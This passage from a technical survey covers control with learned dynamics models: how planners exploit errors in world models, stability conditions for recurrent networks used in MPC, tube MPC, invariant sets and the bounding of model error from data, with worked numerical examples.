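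Learned cost functions need similar care, because a planner applies them to predicted states. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes one trained only on real images. The cost function's error was 74% higher on states predicted by one released world model than on real ones. Training it on both kinds of state reduced the difference to 11%.

### How much failure exploitation explains

Planning does not always exploit the model's mistakes. Six of the 13 combinations in the round-trip study lost at most 8% of their solved problems, and two lost none. A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan, which calls for a better search.

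To distinguish search failures from prediction errors, Jia and colleagues used the model to score a plan known to work. The search is at fault if this plan scores better than everything the planner tried, and the predictions are at fault if a failing candidate scores at least as well. CEM failed on 34 of 96 Push-T problems, and the known plan scored best under DINO-WM in 29 of those failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known plan scored best in none of the 67 failures. The true costs of the failing plans CEM chose there were typically 2.3 times the predicted costs.

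Making the search four times larger raised the number of Push-T problems solved with DINO-WM from 62 to 70 of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 problems, but the number solved fell from 45 to 43. The tasks alone do not explain this difference, because when the team reduced the numerical precision of the Push-T model to 6 bits and changed nothing else, the share of failures due to wrong predictions rose from 22% to 80% on a set of development problems.

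Jia and colleagues attribute 19 of 25 failures on the Wall task to search. This finding and the round-trip study's can both hold, although they seem to conflict. CEM may abandon a working plan for one that the model overrates, and never sample a third plan that works and that the model rates better than both.

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* that better sampling alone prevents many failures. The usual CEM draws the five actions in each block independently, so they largely cancel out and the samples cover little ground. Drawing one action and holding it for the whole block cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the same models, cost functions and number of rollouts. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable without a better model. This figure does not distinguish failures to find a good plan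 from exploitation of the model's errors, since a different planner might avoid both.

What the planner returns also matters. CEM usually returns the mean of its elites, which tends to be less extreme than any single one. On 24 Push-T problems with held actions, only 0.7% of the movements in CEM's plans fell outside the range of the training data, and it solved 21 problems. Another planner, which returned its single best-rated sample, solved six. In its plans, 35.4% of the movements were outside that range, and the median predicted cost was 0.132 while the median true cost was 0.535. The two planners also search differently, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

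Some failures come from the cost function rather than from wrong predictions. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), an exact predictor did slightly worse on TwoRoom than a learned one. At one planning distance, the exact predictor failed 16 problems, and the learned one solved 11 of them. The cost was at fault, because the latent distance to the goal at first rose as the point moved towards the goal. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise warns against blaming the model when the designer has left a hazard out of the cost.

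Short horizons limit how much the planner can exploit the model's errors, since it has fewer actions to combine and the errors have less time to grow. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on Push-T, half of DINO-WM's failures became prediction failures. Crosby and colleagues plan only short corrections for their robot arm and sample along patterns found in recorded actions. They report that this sampling reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

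Replanning repairs many bad plans, whether exploitation or poor search produced them. On Wall and PointMaze, Yin and colleagues counted 179 failures in 600 episodes after the first plan of standard CEM, and 33 after the third. On Push-T with one of the same models, failures fell only from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes. Replanning also does not remove the bias from each new search. On Cube, Tian and colleagues found that CEM with replanning solved 70% of the problems, and 81% when they added the round-trip check to each search.

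## When is a controller built on a learned model stable?

When the model is exact, the stability proof for MPC shows that the plant converges to its target. A designer using a learned model can usually prove only that the plant ends up within a distance of the target that depends on the model's errors. Control engineers state such results using two properties, input-to-state stability (ISS) and incremental input-to-state stability (δISS).

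### ISS and δISS

Let the target be the state zero, and let w be a disturbance that acts on the system from outside. The system is ISS if, from every starting state,

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(max |w(j)|),

where the maximum covers all steps before k. The function β shrinks to zero as k grows, and γ is zero for a zero disturbance and increases with the disturbance's size. ISS therefore promises that the effect of the starting state fades and that the largest disturbance limits what remains.

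δISS compares two trajectories, a and b, of the same system under different inputs:

|x_a(k) − x_b(k)| ≤ β(|x_a(0) − x_b(0)|, k) + γ(max |u_a(j) − u_b(j)|).

Incremental input-to-state stability (δISS) means that two copies of a system with the same inputs converge to each other wherever they start, and that copies with similar inputs end up close together. It is stronger than input-to-state stability (ISS), since every δISS system is also ISS.

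Both properties can describe either the whole control loop, where the external input is a disturbance, or the network alone, where it is the control input. A δISS network makes it much easier to design a stabilising controller, but does not by itself make the loop stable.

### Model error as a disturbance

Write the plant as g(x, u) = f(x, u) + w, where f is the model and w its one-step error. Schoellig and colleagues combine model error and external disturbances in this one term. The loop is ISS if a function V, bounded above and below in terms of the distance to the target as in the exact case, satisfies

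V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −α(|x(k)|) + σ(|w(k)|),

where α and σ are zero at zero and increase from there. Far from the target the first term dominates and V falls. Near the target the second term may be larger, so V can rise again. The state therefore converges to a neighbourhood of the target, but not necessarily to the target itself.

Suppose the closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), where the error w(k) never exceeds 0.05 in magnitude. Then |x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 0.1. From x(0) = 1, the bound is about 0.13 after five steps and approaches 0.1. A constant error of 0.05 makes the state converge to 0.1, so this limit cannot be lowered.

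Model error depends on the state and the input, unlike a gust of wind. This dependence can help. When the model 2x + u controlled the plant 2.2x + u, the error 0.2x was zero at the target and the state reached zero. But if w = 0.6x in the loop above, the state grows by 10% per step and the error grows with it. A stability proof therefore needs a bound on w that holds throughout a region the plant cannot leave.

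### A network with one unit

The recurrent network

x(k+1) = tanh(ax(k) + bu(k))

is simple enough to check by hand. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the difference Δx between two copies satisfies

|Δx(k+1)| ≤ |a||Δx(k)| + |b||Δu(k)|.

Applying this k times gives

|Δx(k)| ≤ |a|ᵏ|Δx(0)| + |b|(1 + |a| + … + |a|ᵏ⁻¹) max |Δu(j)|.

If |a| < 1, the sum in brackets stays below 1/(1 − |a|), so the network is δISS with gain |b|/(1 − |a|). For a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the gain is 2.5. A starting difference of 1 contributes at most 0.11 after ten steps. If the inputs never differ by more than 0.1, the states eventually stay within about 0.25 of each other.

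With a = 1.5 and zero input, two copies of the network that start at 0.1 and −0.1 settle at 0.86 and −0.86. The states stay bounded because tanh is bounded, but the network is neither δISS nor ISS.

In a network with many units, a and b become matrices A and B. The simplest test for δISS is whether the spectral norm of A is below 1. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022) prove a less strict test in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*. If all units use tanh, the network is δISS whenever some diagonal matrix P with positive diagonal entries makes P − AᵀPA positive definite. For example, if A has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), its spectral norm is about 2.1, so the network fails the first test, but it passes the second with P = diag(1, 10). With a single unit, both tests reduce to |a| < 1.

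### Conditions on the weights of larger networks

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have derived similar conditions for the main recurrent architectures, and *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* collects them. The conditions apply to inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for the spectral norm in the NARX and LSTM conditions and for the largest row sum of absolute values in the GRU condition.

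A neural NARX model with one hidden layer and a window of M past steps is δISS if

‖W₂‖ · ‖W_x‖ < 1/(L√M),

where W₂ holds the output weights, W_x the hidden layer's weights on the stored window, and L is the activation function's Lipschitz constant. The square root appears because each new prediction stays in the window for M steps, so its squared error counts M times. The condition can be very strict. With tanh units and five past steps, the product must stay below 0.45. A slow plant with y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + 0.1u(k) is δISS, but any network of this form that reproduces it fails the test, since its prediction changes by 0.9 per unit of change in the last reading.

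The LSTM condition follows the differences between two copies in both state vectors, c and h. Let r_max, i_max and o_max be the largest values the gates can take, and t_max the largest value of the tanh term that feeds c. These follow directly from the weights. No entry of c can then settle above c_max = i_max t_max/(1 − r_max). With U, U_r, U_i and U_o as the weights on h in the tanh term and the three gates, define

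α = i_max‖U‖ + ¼(c_max‖U_r‖ + t_max‖U_i‖).

The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. For equal inputs, the differences satisfy

|Δc(k+1)| ≤ r_max|Δc(k)| + α|Δh(k)|

|Δh(k+1)| ≤ o_max|Δc(k+1)| + ¼ tanh(c_max)‖U_o‖|Δh(k)|.

Both shrink to zero, and the network is δISS, if

r_max + o_max α + ¼(1 − r_max) tanh(c_max)‖U_o‖ < 1 and ¼ r_max tanh(c_max)‖U_o‖ < 1.

The corresponding GRU condition is

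‖U‖(s_max + ¼‖U_s‖) + ¼‖U_r‖(1 + t_max)/(1 − r_max) < 1.

If the gates did not depend on the state, U_s and U_r would be zero and the condition would reduce to ‖U‖s_max < 1, which is similar to |a| < 1 for the single unit. The condition applies once all entries of the state lie between −1 and 1, and every trajectory enters this range in finite time.

Common training software cannot enforce such inequalities directly, so the training loss includes a penalty. If ν is the left side of a condition minus 1, the loss becomes

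prediction error + ω₊ max(0, ν) + ω₋ min(0, ν),

with ω₋ much smaller than ω₊. A violation then costs a lot, while extra margin earns only a small reward. Training continues until ν is negative and the error on validation data stops falling. The penalty itself guarantees nothing, but the designer can calculate ν exactly from the final weights.

In *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020) measured how the constraint affected accuracy and training length. Their simulated plant has four connected water tanks, two pumps and level sensors in only two of the tanks. A GRU with three layers of seven units scored 97.05% with the constraint and 97.21% without it, on a scale where 100% is perfect prediction. The constraint lengthened training from 383 to 640 passes through the data. It suited this plant, which had behaved like a δISS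 system in 2,000 random simulations run beforehand.

In the unconstrained network, ν exceeded 3,000, although its predictions were almost the same as the constrained network's. Because the conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary, a network can miss them by a wide margin and still be usable. The large ν therefore does not show that the unconstrained network is unstable.

A deep network is δISS if every layer meets the condition. Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2023) proved this for LSTMs in *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks*, and trained a constrained two-layer network on data from a real brake-by-wire rig, in which an electric motor builds up the brake pressure. The network scored 88.6%, and a linear model of the rig sometimes predicted impossible negative pressures. They did not test a controller on the rig.

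### An MPC design for LSTM models

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, built a complete controller on these properties. Its observer is the usual copy of the network, corrected by adding a multiple of the output error, y − ŷ, inside each gate. The copy converges even without this correction because the network is δISS, so the designer chooses the multiples only to speed up convergence, subject to a condition that keeps the observer stable.

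The controller minimises a quadratic cost over N steps under limits on the input only. Every permitted input sequence is therefore a valid plan, which guarantees recursive feasibility. The stability proof from the exact case also requires a simple controller κ under which the terminal cost falls by at least the stage cost. Terzi and colleagues can use a κ that holds the input constant at the value corresponding to the target. Because the network is δISS, this input brings it to the target from any state, so the design needs no terminal set.

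For the one-unit network with a = 0.8, a target of zero and stage cost x² + u², the constant input is u = 0. One step then reduces x² to at most 0.64x², so a terminal cost px² satisfies the requirement if 0.64p ≤ p − 1, which holds for p ≥ 2.78. For the LSTM, the terminal cost is a quadratic function of the distances of c and h from their target values. The weights in this function come from a 2×2 matrix inequality based on the bounds for Δc and Δh.

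The resulting theorem states that the target is asymptotically stable if the plant behaves exactly like the LSTM. This is a modest guarantee, since holding the input constant would also bring such a plant to its target. The proof is useful because it allows the designer to optimise for speed and control effort without losing that stability.

### The simulated pH reactor

Terzi and colleagues tested the design on a simulated tank in which acid, buffer and alkaline streams mix. The controller sets the alkaline flow, and a sensor measures the pH of the outflow every 10 seconds. The team trained an LSTM with seven units on 15 experiments of 2,000 samples each, with added noise. It scored 96.5% on a separate test experiment.

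The trained network met the δISS condition with a margin of about 0.05. Its largest gate value r_max was 0.82, and the larger eigenvalue of the matrix that bounds Δc and Δh was 0.95. The bound on the difference between two copies therefore halves about every 14 steps, or 2.3 minutes. The weights on h in all three gates had norms of only 0.01, so the gates responded almost entirely to the current input. The stability penalty may have caused this, or modelling the reactor may not require gates that depend more on h.

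With a horizon of ten steps, the controller followed a series of pH targets between 6 and 8 and kept the flow within its limits, even when it needed the maximum flow. Near pH 8, however, the observer's estimate differed from the real pH by a constant amount. Terzi and colleagues attribute this to the network responding differently to the input than the simulator does. The theorem's central assumption was therefore false even in this simulation, and the loop worked because the error was small.

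A controller can remove such a constant gap by integral action. It keeps a running sum of the tracking error,

z(k+1) = z(k) + y_target − y(k),

and adjusts the input according to z. If the loop settles, z is constant, which is possible only if y equals its target, whatever the model's error. Engineers call this offset-free tracking. MPC can achieve the same effect by adding the last observed prediction error to its next predictions. In the earlier example where a model with a constant offset of 0.05 left the plant at −0.05, this correction brings the state to zero. Schoellig and colleagues note that researchers have extended δISS-based MPC in this way, and D'Amico and colleagues design controllers with explicit integral action. Neither method works unless the loop is still stable with the correction included and the target is attainable within the input limits.

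### What the proof leaves open

Extending the proof to the real plant requires a bound on the model error, and how to define that error is not obvious for recurrent networks. The LSTM for the pH reactor has 14 state variables and the simulator has three, with no correspondence between them, so the error can't be defined as the difference between their states. Terzi and colleagues therefore define the error at the output, writing the measured pH as the network's output plus a disturbance d.

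If the plant and the network are both stable, d is bounded. But the bound could be as wide as the plant's whole operating range, which would make it useless. With a bounded d, the observer's error settles within a set whose size depends on the bound, rather than converging to zero. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* warns that accounting for d may make it impossible to guarantee the observer's convergence.

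δISS also excludes many plants. Suppose a δISS model had two equilibria for the same constant input. Two copies started at these equilibria would stay there, yet δISS requires them to converge, so the equilibria must be the same. A pendulum with zero torque has two, hanging and upright, and no δISS model can represent both. Nor can a δISS model represent the plant 2x + u, where any difference between two states doubles at each step.

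A plant can fail to be δISS without being unstable in the everyday sense. Two drones that start a metre apart and receive identical thrusts stay a metre apart, so no model that includes absolute position is δISS. The property suits chemical reactors and tanks with free outflow much better than vehicles and robots.

### Stability within a region

One response is to require δISS of the network together with a feedback controller, instead of the network alone. D'Amico and colleagues did this with conditions that hold for all states. But saturating units often make this impossible. Consider the network

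x(k+1) = 2x(k) + tanh(u(k)),

which resembles the worked example that introduced MPC, with the input limit built into the network. Once x exceeds 1, no input can stop it from growing.

*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires δISS only within a region. It writes each unit as σ(v) = v − q(v), where q is the unit's deviation from a straight line. The slope of q can come arbitrarily close to 1 if v is unrestricted, but it stays below 1/h, for some h > 1, if v stays within a limited range around zero. A larger h makes the stability conditions easier to satisfy but shrinks the range in which they apply. For tanh, the slope of q is tanh²(v), so h = 2 allows |v| up to 0.88 and h = 4 only up to 0.55.

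In the example, the feedback u = −2x gives x(k+1) = q(2x(k)). Two trajectories move closer together as long as the slope of q is below ½, which holds for |x| < 0.44. So the feedback makes the loop δISS in this region, although the network alone is unstable. The certificate is conservative, because without disturbances this feedback brings the state to zero from any starting point within 0.95 of zero.

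For larger networks, Ravasio and colleagues compute the feedback and the observer by solving linear matrix inequalities, which are convex conditions on matrices. They prove that the main inequality for the feedback can be solved for some small enough region exactly when linear feedback can stabilise the network's linear approximation around zero. The observer needs a matching condition on what can be inferred from the sensor measurements. Disturbances must also be small enough for the state to stay in the region, so the design problem may have no solution for some targets.

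Because the certified region may be small, Ravasio and colleagues use it as the terminal set of an MPC controller. MPC plans a path into the region, and the feedback corrects deviations from that path. The path must keep v within the range where the correction works, which in the example means |u| < 0.88. If disturbances are ignored, the controller can start from |x| up to 0.67 with a horizon of three steps and almost 0.71 with ten. They prove that the MPC problem has a solution at every step if it has one at the start, and that the output converges to a neighbourhood of its target.

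Ravasio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pH process with an eight-state network. With a longer horizon, the controller could reach a wider range of targets. Each plan took 0.34 seconds to compute on average, compared with a sampling time of 15 seconds. But Terzi and colleagues had already modelled this kind of process well with a δISS network, so the test does not show how the method performs on an unstable plant, where it would matter most. The proof still assumes that the plant is the network plus bounded disturbances, and Ravasio and colleagues leave finding those bounds from input and output data alone to future work.

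### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

The usual way to make a feedforward model stable is to limit its Lipschitz constant during training. If the model's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state is below 1 and its dependence on the input is also Lipschitz, it is δISS by the same argument as for the one-unit network. In a residual model, only the learned correction needs a limit. Suppose a feedback controller makes the physical part multiply differences between states by at most 0.5, and the correction depends only on the state, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.3. The full model then multiplies differences by at most 0.8, so they still shrink. Schoellig and colleagues report that researchers have used such arguments to prove stability in practical applications.

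Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by rescaling each layer's weight matrix during training so that its spectral norm stays below a chosen value. This also limits the product of the norms, which is the bound given earlier on the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, a network with three layers, each with a norm of at most 0.9, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.73.

The product of the layers' norms is often far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because it is a bound for the worst case, in which the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose a network has two inputs, two tanh units and two outputs. The first layer multiplies its inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies the units' outputs by 0.1 and 10. The product of the norms is 100, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product also treats every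 unit as operating at its steepest slope and does not account for cancellation. For example, tanh(v) + tanh(−v) is always zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is 2. These overestimates multiply with depth, so if each of ten layers contributes a factor of 1.5, the bound is about 58 times too large.

A loose bound matters in training because normalisation limits the bound, not the network's true Lipschitz constant. Reducing both layers in the two-unit example to a norm of 1 cuts the network's steepest slope from 1 to 0.01. Training may find other weights within the limit that represent the original function, but fewer such weights are available. Some architectures reduce this restriction by combining norm-limited layers with activation functions that preserve the size of gradients.

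A tighter analysis bounds each unit's slope separately and keeps the weight matrices intact. Schoellig and colleagues note that this preserves more information about the network than a single Lipschitz constant. The diagonal matrix test of D'Amico and colleagues and the regional conditions of Ravasio and colleagues both work this way, but they require solving matrix inequalities whose size grows with the network.

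## When can safety limits be guaranteed despite model error?

A stable loop can still cross a safety limit on its way to the target. Input-to-state stability bounds how far from the target the state settles, but a safety limit, such as a reactor's maximum temperature, must hold at every step. Ordinary MPC leaves no margin for error, because the optimal plan often runs exactly along a limit. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019) point out in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* that with hard limits on the state, MPC's built-in tolerance to error can be arbitrarily small or absent.

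Suppose for now that the designer knows an upper bound w on the model's one-step error. One approach, min-max MPC, chooses the plan that performs best under the worst possible sequence of errors. This takes far too much computation for most plants, so designers usually use margins instead.

### Constraint tightening

Constraint tightening means planning with stricter limits than the real ones. Suppose the state must stay between −1 and 1, the model is x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k), and the model's one-step error is at most w = 0.01. By the error-growth formula, the true state can differ from the prediction by up to 0.57 after 20 steps. The planner must therefore keep the state it predicts 20 steps ahead between −0.43 and 0.43.

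This margin is larger than necessary, because it assumes that the controller applies the planned inputs whatever happens. In reality it measures the state and can correct deviations. Suppose it adds −0.2 times the deviation from the plan to each planned input. The deviation e then follows

e(k+1) = 1.1e(k) − 0.2e(k) + error = 0.9e(k) + error,

and it never exceeds 0.1. The table shows the tightened limit on the predicted state in both cases.

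| Steps ahead | Planned inputs only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 26 | no state allowed | 0.91 |

Correcting a deviation of up to 0.09 takes an input of up to 0.018. To leave room for this, the plan uses an input limit of about 0.98 instead of 1.

### Tube MPC

Tube MPC turns this idea into a complete controller. It combines a nominal plan, which assumes a perfect model, with a feedback law that pulls the plant towards the plan. As long as the errors stay within their bound, the plant's true path stays inside a set around the plan, called the tube. If the whole tube lies within the safety limits, the true path therefore does too.

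In the design by Köhler and colleagues, a single number s(k) describes the tube's size at step k. With a constant error bound it follows

s(0) = 0, s(k+1) = ρs(k) + w,

where ρ is the factor by which the feedback shrinks deviations at each step (0.9 in the example). The planner replaces the limit 1 by 1 − s(k). The proof requires several assumptions:

- The one-step error never exceeds w, and sensors measure the whole state.
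- Some feedback law brings any two nearby trajectories of the model closer together by a factor ρ below 1 at each step.
- The terminal set satisfies the tightened limits, and the terminal controller keeps the state inside it despite a small shift.
- The first optimisation has a solution.

A δISS network meets the second assumption without feedback if the differences between its trajectories shrink exponentially. Vehicle models are usually not δISS, but they can meet the assumption if a feedback law can steer the vehicle back onto a planned path.

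The proof of recursive feasibility repairs the shifted plan, which fails when the model is wrong. After the first input, the plant arrives within w of the predicted state x*(1). The new candidate plan follows the rest of the old one, with the feedback law correcting the initial deviation. After k steps it is therefore at most ρᵏw away from the old plan's state x*(k+1). The old plan kept that state within 1 − s(k+1), so the candidate stays within

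1 − s(k+1) + ρᵏw = 1 − s(k),

which is exactly the limit that the new plan must satisfy at step k. The equality holds because s(k+1) is the sum w(1 + ρ + … + ρᵏ), whose last term is ρᵏw. At the end of the horizon, the terminal set has to absorb a shift of ρᴺw, which is only about 0.001 in the example with N = 20. The candidate is thus a valid plan, and the same argument applies at every later step.

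Köhler and colleagues plan afresh from each measured state and apply the first planned input, so the feedback law appears only in the margins and the proof. The designer needs ρ and a few other constants but no formula for the law. Because of the errors, the cost may now rise slightly from one step to the next, so the proof guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target.

### Why meeting a limit now is not enough

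Tube MPC depends on its terminal set to keep the plant safe beyond the horizon. Limits alone cannot do this, as Schoellig and colleagues stress, because a state may satisfy every limit and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, suppose a model gives the next state as 2x + u, where the input u must stay between −1 and 1 and the state x between −2 and 2. A state of 1.2 is well within the limits, but even with the strongest opposing input, u = −1, the next states are 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, and the last exceeds the upper limit.

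A control invariant set excludes such states. From every state in the set, some permitted input keeps the next state in the set, so the plant can stay there forever. The largest such set in the example runs from −1 to 1.

Set recursion finds it by starting with all states that satisfy the limits and removing those from which no input leads back into the set. Some of the remaining states could return only to states just removed, so the recursion repeats the removal until the set stops changing. In the example, the upper end of the set moves from 2 to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. Dividing the states into small intervals and removing only whole intervals makes the recursion stop. With intervals 0.25 wide, the upper end moves from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1, and stays there.

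### Invariant sets for a neural network

Li and colleagues developed algorithms that do this for ReLU networks with several states, using boxes instead of intervals. For each box, the algorithm checks whether a single input takes every state in the box back into the current set. It first calculates a quick outer estimate of the states the network could reach from the box. If this estimate doesn't overlap the set, no input can work. Otherwise, a mixed-integer programme searches for a suitable input. If it finds none, the algorithm splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half, discarding pieces that still fail at a minimum size. The recursion always ends, because the number of boxes is finite and each round except the last removes at least one.

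The test case was the simulated lane-keeping car mentioned earlier, which is 5 m long and 2 m wide and drives in a 3.5 m lane at a constant 6 m/s. Its neural network has two hidden layers, of 8 and 4 units. The model's two states are the sideways positions of the rear axle and, approximately, the front of the car. With steering limited to 5° and a grid of 32 × 32 boxes, the recursion could have taken 1,025 rounds but ended after 27. The computer solved 5,478 mixed-integer programmes at an average of 0.077 seconds each, or about seven minutes in total. A grid of 64 × 64 boxes took 48 rounds and gave a larger invariant set. With 20° of steering, every state in the original safe region belonged to the invariant set.

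The MPC controller then only has to keep the first predicted state in the invariant set. An input that does this always exists, so the optimization problem stays feasible, and it is small enough to solve in milliseconds. The offline calculation also stores a safe input for every box, which can serve as a starting guess for the solver or as a backup controller.

This guarantee holds for the network but does not extend to the plant it models. Li and colleagues trained the network to imitate a standard geometric model of a car, and they leave the difference between the network and that model to future work. Even a small difference matters at the edge of the set. In the example with 2x + u, the input −1 holds the state at exactly 1, but if an error moves the state to 1.01, no input can bring it back into the set.

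A robust invariant set avoids this problem by requiring the property to hold for every error up to w. In the recursion, each box would have to land at least w inside the current set. For 2x + u, the largest set then runs from −(1 − w) to 1 − w, so an error bound of 0.1 shrinks it by a tenth. No such set exists once w exceeds 0.5, because a single error could carry the state from the centre of the set past its edge.

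### Trusted-domain planning

The proofs so far assume that the bound w holds wherever the plant goes. For a learned model, the bound usually comes from measurements and applies only near them. Trusted-domain planners therefore keep the whole tube inside the region where the bound holds. Because the bound is then valid throughout the tube, it guarantees that the plant stays inside.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, define the trusted domain as all state-input pairs within a distance r of a training point. Let ε be the bound on the one-step error in this domain. The planner builds a path by random sampling and accepts a step only if its state and input lie at least ε inside the domain. It also checks that no obstacle lies within ε of the path.

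Their feedback law aims to return to the plan in a single step. If the plant has drifted to x̃(k), the controller looks for an input ũ(k) that satisfies

f(x̃(k), ũ(k)) = x(k+1),

where x(k+1) is the next planned state. The network has the form f(x, u) = f₀(x) + f₁(x)u, so this is a linear equation in the input. If it has a solution, the plant arrives within ε of x(k+1), whatever the previous deviation. The tube therefore keeps the same width however long the plan is. Before accepting a step, the planner verifies that a solution within the input limits exists for every possible deviation up to ε. Because the error bound depends on the input as well, the corrected inputs also need room inside the domain.

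In simulations, Knuth and colleagues compared this planner with one that used a learned model but ignored the domain. On a system with two states, ε was 0.215. Over 70 pairs of start and goal, the plant never strayed more than 0.199 from the trusted plans. With the planner that ignored the domain, the largest deviation in a run averaged 8.7, although the same feedback law was active. Feedback mattered as much as the domain, because without it the plant ended up 12.4 from the goal on average when executing trusted plans.

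On a simplified quadrotor with six states, deviations from trusted plans stayed around 0.01 or less, far below the bound of 0.134. In 500 further runs among obstacles, the quadrotor never collided. Because the trusted planner searched only near the data, it took 100 seconds per plan instead of 15 minutes, but that is still much too slow for replanning in flight.

The one-step feedback law needs at least as many inputs as states. The simplified quadrotor has six of each, but a full quadrotor model has 12 states and four inputs. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) uses a more general law. Along with the model, the method learns a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which the controller steadily reduces deviations from the plan. The controller can therefore return the system to the plan gradually instead of in one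 step. However, the designer must verify that the learned metric and controller are valid throughout the domain.

### What the guarantees cost

Margins restrict the plant even when the model is accurate. The quadrotor kept a distance of 0.134 from obstacles, although its actual deviations were less than a tenth of that. If the margins are too large, the controller has no permitted plan. Köhler and colleagues call tubes based on a Lipschitz constant very conservative for long horizons, since they correspond to setting ρ equal to L.

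Such tubes are harder to keep narrow for models that store past data. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*, note that these models copy most of their stored history unchanged from one step to the next. Their Lipschitz constant, measured in the usual way, is therefore at least 1, so the margin grows at least in proportion to the horizon. A feedback law with ρ below 1 avoids this growth, but it is difficult to prove that one exists for a large learned model.

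Xu and colleagues instead set a separate margin for each prediction step, based on the model's measured errors. In a stress test on a simulated house, this reduced violations of the temperature limits by 99.4% for an online MPC controller and eliminated them for two networks trained to act as controllers. The tightened limits became harder to satisfy as the horizon grew, but better training on multi-step predictions eased this problem.

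Designers often handle infeasibility with soft constraints, which allow violations but penalize them. Schoellig and colleagues explain that for convex problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same plan as hard limits whenever those limits can be met. When they cannot be met, the solver still returns an input, but the plan violates the limits and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

The number of states is a harder obstacle. With 32 boxes per dimension, two states need 1,024 boxes, six need about a billion and 12 need about 10¹⁸. In Li and colleagues' method, each mixed-integer programme grows only linearly with the number of states, and computers can check many boxes in parallel, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially in the worst case. Classical methods that compute safe sets on a grid also scale exponentially. Data requirements grow similarly. Knuth and colleagues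 used nine million training points for the quadrotor, whose states and inputs together span 12 dimensions. A regular grid with that many points would have fewer than four per dimension.

Tube MPC scales much better, because the design by Köhler and colleagues adds only one state and one input to the planning problem, whatever the size of the plant. It also needs only a small terminal set, because the plan steers the system into that set from more distant states.

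### Making the margins smaller

Letting the error bound depend on the state and the input can reduce conservatism, because the planner can use small margins where the model is accurate and larger ones elsewhere. In the framework of Köhler and colleagues, the planner calculates the tube and the plan together, and it avoids regions where the error bound is too large even if no other limit rules them out. At each step, the bound must cover the worst error anywhere in the tube, not just at its centre. Suppose the bound is 0.01 along the plan but rises by 0.05 for every unit of distance from it. The tube then follows s(k+1) = 0.95s(k) + 0.01, and its size after 20 steps is 0.13, compared with 0.09 for a constant bound of 0.01.

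Another option is to optimise the feedback along with the plan. The tube can then be narrow towards an obstacle and wide in a harmless direction, whereas a tube described by the single number s(k) has a fixed shape. This adds unknowns to the planning problem. Köhler and colleagues calculate that one such method adds n(n+1)/2 states and mn inputs for a plant with n states and m inputs, or 78 states and 48 inputs for a full quadrotor model.

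*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) combines both ideas and optimises the feedback with a technique called system level synthesis. The method also lets the plant leave the training data temporarily, because keeping it within a trusted domain requires dense data. A simulated car had to cross a strip with no training data, where the steering and acceleration differed from what the network had learned. Over ten runs, MPC without margins failed twice, a version with equal margins in every direction failed once, and the full method never failed, but ten runs are too few to rank these three controllers reliably. A simulated 12-state quadcopter succeeded in eight of ten runs with the full method and in four of ten without margins.

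Each plan took about 130 ms for the car and 222 ms for the quadcopter, compared with 54 ms and 63 ms without margins. To reach these times, Srinivasan and colleagues ran one solver iteration per step and left out the margin for linearisation error, which they found to be small. The full proof therefore does not cover the program they ran.

A designer can also accept a small probability of violating the limits. *A Constraint-Tightening Approach to Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) does this for errors that depend on the state and the input, and reports better performance than with worst-case margins. If the errors in the example were independent and spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, a margin of 0.04 after 20 steps would be enough more than 99% of the time, compared with 0.09 in the worst case. But a network's errors are not independent, because the same state and input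 always give the same error, and nearby ones give similar errors. Along a smooth path, the errors can therefore add up almost as they do in the worst case.

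## Can the model's error be bounded from data, and does the bound hold outside the data?

Robust controllers need a bound on the model's one-step error, but a designer can measure that error only at the states and inputs in the data. Measurements alone can't limit it anywhere else, because infinitely many plants agree with the same recordings and differ between and beyond them. As Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, point out, reliable estimates are impossible for arbitrary error functions. Every bound therefore adds an assumption, and the four usual kinds behave differently far from the data:

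| Source of the bound | What the designer must assume | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz argument | a known limit on how fast the error changes | the bound grows with distance |
| Gaussian process | an error that is smooth in a specified sense | the bound widens to a fixed maximum |
| Ensemble of networks | networks that disagree wherever they are wrong | the spread may stay small |
| Conformal prediction | new errors that arise in the same way as the measured ones | the bound may stay small |

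### Lipschitz bounds from sampled errors

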